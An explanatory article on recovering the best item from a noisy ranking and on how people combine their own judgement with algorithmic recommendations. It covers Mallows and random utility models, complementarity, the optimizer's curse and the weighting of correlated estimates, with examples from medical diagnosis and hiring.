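# Finding the best item from a noisy ranking, and how people use algorithmic recommendations

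## What does it mean to find the best item from a noisy ranking?

Finding the best item from a noisy ranking means picking the best option from a set with the help of a list whose order is partly wrong. For example, a doctor has to choose one diagnosis for a patient's record, and an algorithm has processed the same record and listed possible diagnoses from most to least likely. The algorithm makes mistakes, so the right diagnosis may be second on the list, or seventh, or missing. The doctor makes mistakes too, but often different ones, because she has talked with the patient while the algorithm has drawn on many old records. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) start from this case and ask when the doctor and the algorithm together are more likely to choose the right diagnosis than either alone. An employer with one interview slot and a ranked list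 of applicants from a job site has much the same problem.

The errors in such lists can be large. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, gave a medical language model 302 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked for ten diagnoses each time. The right one was somewhere on the list in 177 cases and at the top in 89. In the other 88, anyone who simply took the first entry would have been wrong with the answer a few lines further down. That model is old by now, but newer ones still misplace the answer. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, ran a later system on referral letters for 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases. It named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases and put the correct diagnosis first in 35. ("Correct"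 is a little soft here: only 26 of the patients had reached a diagnosis, and for the rest the yardstick was the specialists' leading hypothesis.)

### Items, true order and noise

Suppose there are n items, where x1 is the best, x2 is the second best, and so on down to xn. Nobody sees this true order directly.

The true order of possible diagnoses is a fact about the patient, but the true order of films or restaurants depends on the taste of whoever is choosing, so two people can have different true orders over the same list. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes noise from misalignment. A person is noisy if she cannot reliably pick out the item she would like best. She is misaligned with an algorithm if her true order differs from the one the algorithm aims at. A horror fan using a recommender built around comedies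 is misaligned with it even if she never misjudges a film.

A noisy ranking is an ordering drawn at random around a central order, which is the ordering the ranker produces most often. For a competent ranker, the central order is the true order. Individual draws usually differ from it by a swapped pair or two, and seldom by a complete reversal. The algorithm itself can be deterministic, since the randomness can represent missing information, such as a blood test, or the particular data used for training. Some researchers model the noise by counting reversed pairs, and others by adding random error to each item's value and then sorting.

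Top-item recovery is the task of choosing x1 when no other choice counts as a success. In Song and colleagues' definition, only one item has any value to the person, so getting x2 is as bad as getting xn.

### The chance of being right and the value of the choice

That last condition is strict, and many decisions don't meet it. Suppose three applicants are worth 100, 95 and 20 to a firm. One hiring method picks the best applicant 60% of the time and the worst otherwise. Another picks the best only 50% of the time and the runner-up otherwise. The first method yields an average of 68 and the second 97.5, so any sensible firm would prefer the second, even though it finds the best applicant less often.

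Statisticians who compare simulated designs or medical treatments have separate names for the two goals. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, list three common measures:

- the probability of correct selection, which is the chance that the chosen item is x1;
- the probability of good selection, which is the chance that the chosen item is x1 or within a set margin of it;
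- the expected opportunity cost, which is the average of v(x1) − v(chosen item), where v is an item's value.

Top-item recovery uses the probability of correct selection, which is equivalent to assigning a loss of 0 for choosing the best item, x1, and 1 for choosing any other. This measure can favor a different method than opportunity cost does. In the hiring example, the method that is right more often has an opportunity cost of 32, compared with 2.5 for the other method.

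Maximizing the chance of finding the best item also maximizes expected value when one candidate has a high value and all the others share a lower one. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) studies this setting, which it calls the superstar case. If the star is worth v1, every other candidate is worth v2, and P is the chance of choosing the star, the expected value of the choice is v2 + (v1 − v2)·P, which increases linearly with P. Top-item recovery is the version with v2 set to zero. It is therefore a reasonable goal when one option is clearly better than the rest and it hardly matters which of the others one chooses by mistake.

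Diagnosis looks like the obvious case, but researchers score it inconsistently. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, accepted only the exact disease, and marked "dystonia" wrong where the answer was "primary hereditary dystonia". McDuff and colleagues also had specialists grade whole lists on a five-point scale, with four points for a list that contained something very close to the right answer. Which scoring method is better presumably depends on whether the near miss leads to the same treatment. Where one can estimate the loss from a mistake, in money or in patients' health, Chick and colleagues would weigh it against the cost of gathering more evidence and derive the acceptable error rate from that comparison.

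Top-item recovery has a practical advantage for theory because it requires knowing only which item is best, not how much better it is than the others.

### Three ways to use the list

The simplest way to use a ranking is to take the first item. In their hiring paper, Donahue and colleagues explain that this is right when the expected value of a candidate falls with each step down the list and the employer knows nothing beyond the list. Under those conditions, a more accurate ranking can only help the employer.

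Employers usually have information beyond the ranking and can combine the two. In the same paper, the extra information is only whether each candidate already has a job. Being employed suggests quality, because other firms may have spotted the person first, but it also makes the candidate more likely to refuse an offer. A manager who takes this into account may have reason to pass over the top candidate. Combining can also mean merging two complete lists, for instance by a weighted vote. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports an analysis of over 2,000 written medical cases in which mixed groups of physicians and language models produced better lists of diagnoses than single physicians, single models, or groups of only physicians or only models.

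The remaining way is the shortlist, in which the algorithm shows its top k items out of n and the person chooses one. A map application does this when it offers a few of the thousands of possible routes. The algorithm in effect decides alone when k = 1, and the person does when k = n. For any k in between, they decide jointly, and x1 can be lost either because the algorithm leaves it off the list or because the person picks something else.

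Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias assume that the person can choose only from the shortlist, because the full set is too large to go through. They mention other arrangements, such as voting or going down the algorithm's list until the person reaches their own favourite, but many of these would require the person to examine more than k items. Real settings often restrict the person less than the model does. In the study by Li and colleagues, for example, doctors saw six diseases suggested by a language model but could name one that was not among them.

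### Complementarity

If the doctor does better with the list than without it, the doctor may still add nothing to the algorithm. Complementarity is the stricter condition that the person and the algorithm together do better than either does alone. In top-item recovery, this means the pair is strictly more likely to end up with x1 than the better of the two alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) states the general condition in terms of error, requiring the pair's loss to be lower than both the person's loss and the algorithm's loss.

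In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) split complementarity into two inequalities. The first requires the person and algorithm together to do better than the person alone, and the second requires them to do better than the algorithm alone. A system that satisfies only the first achieves what they call human augmentation. This is easy to achieve when the algorithm is better than the person. For example, a weak judge who copies a strong algorithm half the time will improve but still do worse than the algorithm.

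In the orthopaedic study, doctors who saw a language model's suggestions still did worse on average than the model. Forty-two doctors diagnosed 40 rare-disease cases, then saw the model's main diagnosis with five alternatives and diagnosed the same cases again. Mid-career doctors went from 42% correct to 69%, and senior doctors from 59% to 83%. The model had put the right disease first in 36 of the 40 cases, or 90%, so a doctor who copied its first suggestion every time would have scored above both groups' averages. Li and colleagues ran both rounds on the same day, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the cases a second time, but that cannot explain why the doctors stayed below the model.

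*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that produced both outcomes with the same design and an algorithm of the same accuracy.

| Task | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Together | Person helped? | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

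Their meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 suggests that the hotel result is more typical. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The results varied widely between studies, and the AI systems tested are now several generations old.

Complementarity is not always the right goal. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that if law or safety rules out letting the algorithm decide alone, it is reasonable to compare the pair with the unaided person. When many people share one algorithm, a related goal is what Song and colleagues call uplift, which means that every type of user does better with the algorithm than without it. Unlike complementarity, uplift does not require a comparison with the algorithm alone. Complementarity is also only a relative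 measure. Ferrario and colleagues note that a poor judge and a poor algorithm can achieve it by doing slightly less badly together, and that the definition doesn't include the size of the gain or the time and effort it took.

### Three items, two rankers

A case with three items, x1, x2 and x3, shows how a shortlist can produce complementarity and how it can fail to. The algorithm and the person each draw a noisy ranking of the items. Both rankings have the true order as their central order and are equally accurate, so the person is as likely as the algorithm to draw any given ordering. The draws are independent, so a mistake by the algorithm does not make a mistake by the person more or less likely. The algorithm then shows its top two items, and the person picks whichever of the two they ranked higher.

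The example is easy to judge because the person and the algorithm are equally accurate, so helping the person is the same as achieving complementarity.

| Algorithm's ranking | Person's ranking | Algorithm alone | Person alone | Shortlist of two | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x1, x3 | x1, x3, x2 | x2 | x1 | x2 and x1 | x1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | x2, x1, x3 | x3 | x2 | x3 and x1 | x1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | x1, x2, x3 | x2 | x1 | x2 and x3 | x2 |
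| x1, x3, x2 | x2, x3, x1 | x1 | x2 | x1 and x3 | x3 |

In the top row, the person corrects the algorithm. In the row below, which Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias use as an example, both rank the wrong item first, but the pair still ends up with x1 because the algorithm has removed the item that would have misled the person. This can happen because, with three or more items, the two can make different mistakes. If both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they must have given the same answer, so a pair that sticks to any shared answer would be wrong too.

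In the bottom two rows, the person and the algorithm do worse together than one of them would have done alone. When the algorithm ranks the items x2, x3, x1, it drops x1, the best item, so the person, who ranked it first, can't choose it. In the last row, the algorithm alone would have picked the best item, but the person chooses the worst of the three from the shortlist. Whether the shortlist is worth having depends on how often the rankings in the upper rows occur compared with those in the lower rows, which depends on the noise.

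### The person in the model and the person at the screen

All of this assumes that the person ranks the items before seeing the shortlist, ignores the order in which the algorithm presents them, and chooses from the list using only their own ranking. Campagner and colleagues describe independence between the person's judgement and the algorithm's as an idealised baseline that many real deployments will not meet. A doctor may start to find a diagnosis plausible because it is at the top of the screen, while other people distrust an algorithm and discount what it suggests. Either habit changes the final column of the table, even if the algorithm's accuracy stays the same.

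We can calculate what a shortlist would achieve if people used it in a given way, but we need experiments to find out how they use it. Their use may also change with experience. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and finds that human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants learned afterwards whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants had that feedback and with losses when they did not. The studies differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds up, the same list could be more useful to the same person after a month of feedback than on the first day, and a model that assumes the person's behaviour stays fixed would miss the difference.

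## How likely is the top-ranked item to be the best?

Calculating how often each ranking occurs in the three-item example requires a rule that gives every possible ranking a probability. One such rule counts reversed pairs, and another adds error to the items' values. The two rules can give the same probability that x1 comes first among three items, but their results can differ by a factor of nine when there are a hundred.

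### Counting reversed pairs

The Mallows model, which dates from 1957, needs only a central order and one number for the noise. A pair of items is reversed if the ranking has them the other way round from the central order. With the central order x1, x2, x3, the ranking x2, x1, x3 reverses one pair. The ranking x2, x3, x1 reverses two, because x1 now stands behind both of the others. Each reversed pair multiplies the probability of a ranking by q = exp(−φ), where φ is the accuracy parameter, so a ranking with d reversed pairs has probability

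q^d / Z, with Z = (1 + q)(1 + q + q²) … (1 + q + … + q^(n−1)).

Z is the sum of the weights of all the rankings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. At φ = 0 every ordering is equally likely, and as φ grows, more of the probability goes to the central order. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) uses φ for what is here called q, so a high φ there means a noisy ranking.

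For three items and φ = 1, q is 0.368 and the six rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Reversed pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 48.6% |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 17.9% |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 17.9% |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2 | 6.6% |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | 6.6% |
| x3, x2, x1 | 3 | 2.4% |

The rankings in the top two rows have x1 in first place, and their probabilities add up to 66.5%. An algorithm or a person working alone at φ = 1 therefore finds the best item about two times in three, which is the baseline for the three-item example from here on. Adding the two rankings with x1 in second place gives a 91.0% chance that x1 is in one of the first two places.

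Adding up rows is hopeless for ten items, which have 3.6 million orderings, but there is a shortcut. Suppose x1 stands in position i. Then i − 1 items are ahead of it, and each of them forms one reversed pair with x1, which contributes a factor of q^(i−1). Any other reversed pairs are among the remaining items, and their total weight is the same wherever x1 stands, so it cancels. Therefore

P(x1 in position i) = q^(i−1) / (1 + q + … + q^(n−1)).

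The denominator is a geometric series that sums to (1 − q^n)/(1 − q). Taking i = 1, and then adding up positions 1 to k, gives

P(x1 first) = (1 − q) / (1 − q^n)

P(x1 in the first k) = (1 − q^k) / (1 − q^n).

The second formula is the chance that a shortlist of size k contains the best item. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) explains that an item's chance of coming first falls exponentially with the number of items above it in the central order. In the example, x2 comes first 24.5% of the time and x3 9.0%.

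Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, describe a process that produces exactly these probabilities. Someone compares every pair of items separately, gets each comparison right with probability p, and starts over whenever the answers form a circle (x1 over x2, x2 over x3, x3 over x1). Here q = (1 − p)/p, so φ = 1 corresponds to getting each pair right 73% of the time. Without the restarts, x1 would beat both of its rivals only 53% of the time. The restarts raise that to 66.5% because they discard the circular answers, in which x1 never beats both rivals.

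### Adding error to values

The Mallows model does not represent how much better one item is than the next. In a random utility model, each item has a true value v, the ranker perceives v plus a random error, and the items are ranked by perceived value. The errors are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the ranker is more likely to reverse two items when their true values are close. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) treats a wide family of error distributions together, including the two most commonly used, the Gaussian and the Gumbel.

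With Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the chance that x1 comes first is an integral:

P(x1 first) = ∫ f(t) · F(t + (v1 − v2)/σ) · … · F(t + (v1 − vn)/σ) dt.

Here f is the density of the standard normal distribution and F is its cumulative distribution function. When x1's error is t standard deviations, each factor F is the chance that one particular rival ends up below x1. The integral averages the product of these factors over all values of t. With two items, the formula reduces to F((v1 − v2)/(σ√2)). For longer lists, one usually evaluates the integral by computer.

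Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives results for three evenly spaced items. If neighbouring values are 0.8σ apart, the best item gets the highest score 66% of the time, almost exactly the baseline above. This rises to 73% at a spacing of 1σ and 92% at 2σ.

Gumbel errors have a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Their attraction is that the integral has an exact solution. If β is the scale of the noise,

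P(x1 first) = exp(v1/β) / (exp(v1/β) + … + exp(vn/β)).

This is the Plackett–Luce model. It produces the rest of the ranking by removing the winner and applying the same formula to the remaining items. Alovisetti and colleagues note that the gap between two items' values is β times the logarithm of the ratio of their chances of winning, so one can estimate values by counting how often each item comes first. In the model, that ratio stays the same whatever else is on the list, which is convenient but not always realistic. If two applicants have nearly identical records, an algorithm that overrates one will probably overrate the other too, which violates the model's assumption of independent errors.

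### What happens as the list gets longer

In the table below, the noise stays fixed as the list grows. In both random utility models, x1 is better than its rivals, which are all as good as one another. Its lead is the same size relative to the errors in both models, because 2β is 1.56 standard deviations of a Gumbel error.

| Items | Mallows, φ = 1 | Gaussian, lead of 1.56σ | Plackett–Luce, lead of 2β |
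|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.5% | 78% | 79% |
| 10 | 63.2% | 53% | 45% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 19% | 7% |

Under the Mallows model, going from ten items to a hundred makes no visible difference to the chance that the top-ranked item is the best. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) sets out a standard way of drawing Mallows rankings that shows why. Start with the best item, x1, then insert x2, x3 and so on, each at a random place that is more likely to be near the bottom. At φ = 1, x2 goes ahead of x1 27% of the time. If x1 is still first, x3 has a 9% chance of going ahead of it. By the tenth item, the chance is about 1 in 13,000. Each new item is worse than all the earlier ones and so less likely to take first place, which is why x1's chance of being first settles at 1 − q.

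In the other two columns, all the rivals are equally good, and each has its own chance of a large upward error. With 99 rivals, at least one usually has a very large one. The probability that the top-ranked item is the best falls more steeply under Plackett–Luce because very large upward errors are more common with Gumbel noise than with Gaussian noise.

Most of the disagreement between the two models comes from how the other items' values are spaced, not from the type of noise. If the values under Plackett–Luce fall by β at each step down the true order, the weights are 1, q, q² and so on, with q = exp(−1). The chance that x1 comes first is then (1 − q)/(1 − q^n), the same formula as under Mallows, so it levels off in the same way as n grows. The models still differ on lower places. With three items, x1 is in the top two 94.7% of the time under this version of Plackett–Luce and 91.0% under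 Mallows, so a model that correctly predicts how often x1 comes first can still be wrong about how often it makes a shortlist.

The Mallows model is also less plausible for long lists. In the pair-by-pair story, one restarts until all the answers fit a consistent order, and with many pairs an attempt almost never succeeds. Braverman and Mossel (2018), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, compare this with keeping the inconsistent answers. If those answers are kept, the chance that the best item wins the most comparisons falls roughly as one over the square root of n, whereas under Mallows it stays constant.

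Boehmer and colleagues examined media rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts, and the stages of the Tour de France. In all three, the amount of disagreement between rankings stayed about the same as the lists got longer, whereas under a Mallows model with fixed φ it should have shrunk towards zero. When they fitted the model to Spotify charts, q was about 0.6 for charts of 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for charts of 160. By the formula above, those values imply a 40% and a 20% chance that the top song comes first. Applying the noise estimate from the short charts to the long ones would therefore overstate that chance by a factor of two.

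Their preferred fix is a normalised Mallows model, which holds the expected share of reversed pairs constant and lets q rise with n, so that new items in effect join the ranking among the old ones instead of at the bottom. They think the original version could still suit a list like a published ranking of the best smartphones, where the extra entries are worse than those already there. A list of possible diagnoses is probably similar, since the fiftieth disease is usually far-fetched. Job applications are different because there is no reason to expect the hundredth to arrive to be worse than the first, so a random utility model or the normalised version seems safer for them.

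### Why the winner's score is too high

When a ranking comes with scores, the top score is too high on average, even if every score is unbiased. This is because an item reaches the top partly by being good and partly by having a favourable error.

In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. A decision-maker who takes it expects 0.85 and gets nothing. This is the optimizer's curse. It gets weaker as the options move apart, but slowly. At a spacing of one standard deviation, where the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, the average disappointment is still 0.54. (Their 2006 paper had put it at 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

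Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how much the top score overestimates the item's quality on average. If N items are equally good, the overestimate is σ·m(N), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is 0.85 for three items, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The top score therefore becomes less trustworthy as candidates are added. If the items differ in quality, the overestimate is σ·√(1 − λ)·m(N), where λ is the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences.

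Suppose applicants' true abilities average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and a test measures them with an error that also has a standard deviation of 10. Half of the variance in scores is real, so λ = 0.5. The best score among three applicants averages 72, but the ability behind it averages only 66. To correct this, pull each score towards the mean:

estimate = μ + b(score − μ), with b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

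Here μ is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of true values, and s is the standard deviation of the error. In the example, b is 100/200 = 0.5, so a score of 72 shrinks to 66, which is the average true value of items with that score. The estimate stays close to the score when the measurement is precise (b near 1) and moves almost all the way to the mean when it is very noisy.

*SAGE* (2026) applies this formula to a system that tests variants of a language model's prompt and promotes the winner in each round. Chaining the winners' observed gains gave a total improvement of 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistically biased. The noise in each measurement was larger than the real spread between prompts, so b was below one half for a typical candidate and the correction was large.

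If every score is equally noisy, shrinking makes the forecast more accurate but keeps the order the same, so x1's chance of coming first doesn't change. If some scores are noisier than others, shrinking can move a noisy 80 below a more reliable 70. The method also depends on good estimates of μ and τ, which are hard to get from three applicants and no past data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants the best option cares about regret, while someone who has to justify the decision to others also needs an accurate estimate of the chosen option's value.

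### A huge pool or a few careful looks

An algorithm can search far more candidates than a person can, but in some cases searching more candidates makes up for noisy evaluations only up to a definite limit. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) studies one such case, in which a dating platform builds an AI imitation of each user and lets the imitations meet. The alternative is to meet a few people in person.

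In Liang's model, a personality is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The person searching is at the centre, everyone else is scattered uniformly within a distance of one, and closer people are better matches. Meeting someone in person reveals the true distance. The platform has only the clones, which are the true points plus Gaussian noise, and it picks the person whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone. Liang measures success by the average true distance to the chosen match, which is not quite the same as the probability of choosing the best match.

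Adding candidates improves the platform's results only up to a point. With a large enough pool, the platform will find a clone that matches perfectly, but the person behind that clone is still some distance away because noise may have produced the match. With one attribute and noise of 0.05, that distance averages about 0.056. The best of m people met in person is on average 1/(m + 1) away, so meeting 17 people gives a better average result than searching any number of clones.

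Liang proves that two meetings are enough when there are sufficiently many attributes. In a simulation with 10,000 candidates and a noise variance of 0.05, the crossover is at around 150 attributes.

With 150 attributes, neither the platform nor meeting two people achieves much. By Liang's formulas, a random stranger is then on average 0.993 away from a perfect match, and the better of two strangers is 0.990 away. In so many dimensions, nearly everyone is nearly equally incompatible. The model also assumes that people judge compatibility perfectly when they meet, which few people would claim to do. The platform's limit depends on the noise, and for any fixed number of attributes its best match approaches a perfect one as the clones become more accurate. Liang acknowledges that the two-person result is much weaker if compatibility depends on a handful of traits, or if a few core traits predict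 the rest. I think the one-attribute result holds up better as a general warning that a larger pool cannot remove the error in each evaluation.

### Asking for more than one ranking

Unlike adding candidates, combining several rankings of the same candidates reduces the noise, provided the rankings' errors are independent. Arbuzov's formulas show that averaging removes only the error that judges do not share. For example, suppose several rankers each rank the three items independently at φ = 1, and an item gets two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third. If the item with the most points wins and ties are broken at random, the chance that x1 wins is 66.5% with one ranking, 69.3% with two and 77.9% with three.

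This points system is the Borda count. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is the best way to pick the item most likely to be x1 when the noise is high enough. Taking the first item of the single most likely true order does not always give that item, because a different item may come first in many orders that are each less likely but more likely in total. Finding the best choice at every noise level is computationally hard, but in their experiments the Borda count also did well at more realistic noise levels.

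For longer lists, Braverman and Mossel bound the error from averaging each item's position across r independent Mallows rankings of n items. With high probability, every item's average position is within a distance proportional to log(n)/(φr) of its true position. Doubling either the number of rankings or φ halves this bound. The length of the list matters much less, since going from 10 items to 100 only doubles the bound.

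Often we see only each ranker's first choice, as when a customer buys one product out of ten. In the three-item example, a second opinion of this kind does not help. If the two first choices differ, we can only toss a coin, so x1's chance stays at 66.5%. With three opinions it rises to 76.8%, only slightly lower than with the full rankings.

The gap is much larger for someone who wants the whole order. Alovisetti and colleagues ask how many responses it takes to recover a ranking in which the only mistakes are between items whose values differ by less than a tolerance ε. If V is an upper limit on the variance of the noise, the worst-case numbers are, apart from logarithmic factors,

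- V/ε² with full rankings;
- V/(Pmin·ε²) when only winners are visible, where Pmin is the chance of winning for the item that wins least often.

Provably, no method can do better in either case, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of responses needed. The extra factor of 1/Pmin arises because a list of winners contains information about two items only when one of them wins. If the weakest item comes first in one response out of a hundred, this factor multiplies the number of responses needed to recover the order by about a hundred. Finding only x1 avoids the worst of this increase, because x1 wins most often.

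Between these extremes, a ranker might report the top m items. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that finding a nearly best item takes at least about n/(m·ε²)·ln(1/δ) such reports, where δ is the permitted chance of failure and ε here measures how far the chosen item may fall short of the best. That is m times fewer than when only winners are reported. A later paper, *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019), gives a method that achieves this saving and explains that it arises because a top-m list contains about m times as many pairwise comparisons as a single winner.

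### Choosing what to compare next

The analysis so far takes the rankings as given. Someone who can choose which items to compare, and see each result before choosing again, can skip many comparisons, because there is no need to rank items that have almost no chance of being the best.

*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives an algorithm that picks pairs to compare one at a time and stops when the chance of naming the wrong top k is at most δ. The algorithm's answer can be wrong only if the data point to the wrong order for at least one boundary pair, meaning a pair with one item in the true top k and one outside it. With 100 items and k = 1, 99 of the 4,950 pairs are boundary pairs. Goldberger and Rudi treat the problem as a game in which a designer spreads comparisons over the pairs and an adversary looks for the boundary pair whose order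 those comparisons leave least certain. After each result, the algorithm updates its estimates of the items' values and directs more comparisons towards settling the least certain boundary pairs.

As the permitted error δ becomes very small, the expected number of comparisons approaches log(1/δ)/Γ. Here Γ is the most information that one comparison can provide, on average, against the wrong answer that is hardest to rule out. Goldberger and Rudi prove that their algorithm reaches this limit, and no algorithm with the same guarantee can do better. Because of the logarithm, cutting the permitted error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of comparisons. A small gap between x1 and x2 makes Γ small, so close contests need more comparisons.

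The guarantee applies in the limit as the error rate δ approaches zero. At ordinary error rates, the algorithm does not always do better than earlier methods. In simulations at δ = 1%, it needed fewer comparisons than earlier methods when the items' values were scattered at random over a fixed range. But when the values were evenly spaced and the list grew long, an older method called SEEKS stopped sooner, because the algorithm's stopping rule is too cautious when the values cover a wide range. In some cases, even a version that knew the ideal mix of comparisons in advance needed more comparisons than the older methods.

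Few employers could collect as many comparisons as such guarantees require. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) start from a small fixed budget and aim to keep the expected opportunity cost low, so choosing an item slightly worse than the best counts for less than choosing a much worse one. Evaluators can give an item a thumbs up or down, or say which of two they prefer. Ratings take little effort and quickly separate good items from bad ones, but they are poor at separating two strong candidates. Comparisons are better for that, but they are wasteful at the start, when most pairs include a weak item. It therefore makes sense to begin mostly with ratings and move towards comparisons as the leaders emerge. A comparison can also provide information about items that weren't in it. If A beats B, C beats D, and then B beats C, the last result raises the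 estimate of A and lowers that of D.

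## When should a decision-maker pass over the top-ranked item?

A decision-maker who has only the ranking should choose the top item if expected value falls with each rank. They should pass it over only if they know something the ranking doesn't reflect and that knowledge outweighs the ranking's evidence.

How a decision-maker should weigh the algorithm's information against their own depends on the form each takes. If both the algorithm and the person put a number on each item, the person should use a weighted average. If the algorithm gives only an order and the person knows one yes-or-no fact about each item, the person should limit how far down the list they look.

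### Weighting two estimates

Suppose an algorithm and a manager each estimate an applicant's ability on a scale of 0 to 100. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of σ1 = 6 and the manager's of σ2 = 8. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate is most precise when the manager's number gets the weight

w = σ1² / (σ1² + σ2²)

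and the algorithm's gets the rest. Here w is 36/100 = 0.36. The variance of the combined error is σ1²σ2²/(σ1² + σ2²), which gives a standard deviation of 4.8, lower than either alone.

Suppose the algorithm scores applicant A at 80 and applicant B at 76, while the manager scores A at 66 and B at 78. The weighted averages are 75.0 for A and 76.7 for B, so the manager should pass over the algorithm's top-ranked applicant. A leads by 4 points on the algorithm's scores and B leads by 12 on the manager's, so B has the higher average whenever the manager's weight is above 4/16 = 0.25.

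Often the errors are correlated, because both judges have read the same flattering reference. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, sets out the formulas for two estimates whose errors have correlation ρ:

w = (σ1² − ρσ1σ2) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

combined variance = σ1²σ2²(1 − ρ²) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2).

With ρ = 0.5, the manager's weight drops to 12/52 = 0.23 and the combined standard deviation rises to 5.8. The averages become 76.8 for A and 76.5 for B, so the manager should now keep A, the top-ranked applicant, even though the four scores haven't changed.

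The weight on the less precise estimate, here the manager's, is zero at ρ = σ1/σ2, which is 0.75 in this example, and negative at higher correlations. At ρ = 0.9 the weight is −0.53, so if the algorithm's estimate is 70 and the manager's is 74, the best estimate is 67.9, below both. This is because, at that correlation, the manager's error is on average 1.2 times the algorithm's and in the same direction, so a higher estimate from the manager suggests that both are too high.

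Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit the optimal weights for two forecasts to Bates and Granger in 1969. They also describe the forecast combination puzzle, in which plain averages often beat weights that should in theory be better. The weights depend on estimated variances and correlations, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

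In the hiring example, equal weights work well when the errors are independent, because the error of a plain average has a standard deviation of 5.0, close to the optimal 4.8. If the errors are correlated (ρ = 0.5), the average's standard deviation rises to 6.1, and the manager would do slightly better to drop her own estimate and use the algorithm's.

### Evidence the algorithm has already used

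A manager rarely knows ρ, but she may have some idea of how much of her evidence the algorithm has also seen. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) derive the correlation from this shared evidence. In their model, the algorithm and the person each average a set of cues from a common pool, and the two sets may overlap. The cues are equally informative and have independent errors. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the algorithm's cues that the person already has.

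The numbers above fit an algorithm with 64 cues and a manager with 36. If they share no cues, seeing the algorithm's estimate can cut the variance of the manager's error from 64 to 23. If they share 24, λ is 0.375, ρ is 0.5, and the variance falls only to 33. If the algorithm has all 36 of the manager's cues, ρ is 0.75 and her estimate gets zero weight because it adds no information. ρ can't go higher than this in the model, so negative weights require another source of shared error, such as a manager who overreacts to a reference the algorithm also uses.

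A manager who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice. With 24 shared cues, she gives her own estimate a weight of 0.36 when it should be 0.23. This makes very little difference on average, because the standard deviation is about 5.8 either way. But it can change the choice in a close case, and here it would lead her to hire B when A is the better choice.

Double counting does more damage when the algorithm is weak. Suppose the algorithm uses only nine cues and the manager already has all nine, so she should ignore it. If she treats it as an independent opinion, she gives it a weight of 0.2, and her standard deviation rises from 8.0 to 8.5. Amin and colleagues prove that any algorithm helps a person who double-counts this way if λ is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if its precision (one over its error variance) is more than 2λ − 1 times the precision of what the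 person knew beforehand.

Two weak signals can together justify a decision that neither would justify alone, if they come from separate evidence. In Amin and colleagues' example, a disease affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the algorithm each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

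In all these formulas, the weight depends on the person's evidence. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people instead tend to use roughly the same weight whether or not they know something useful about the case.

### One star, free or busy

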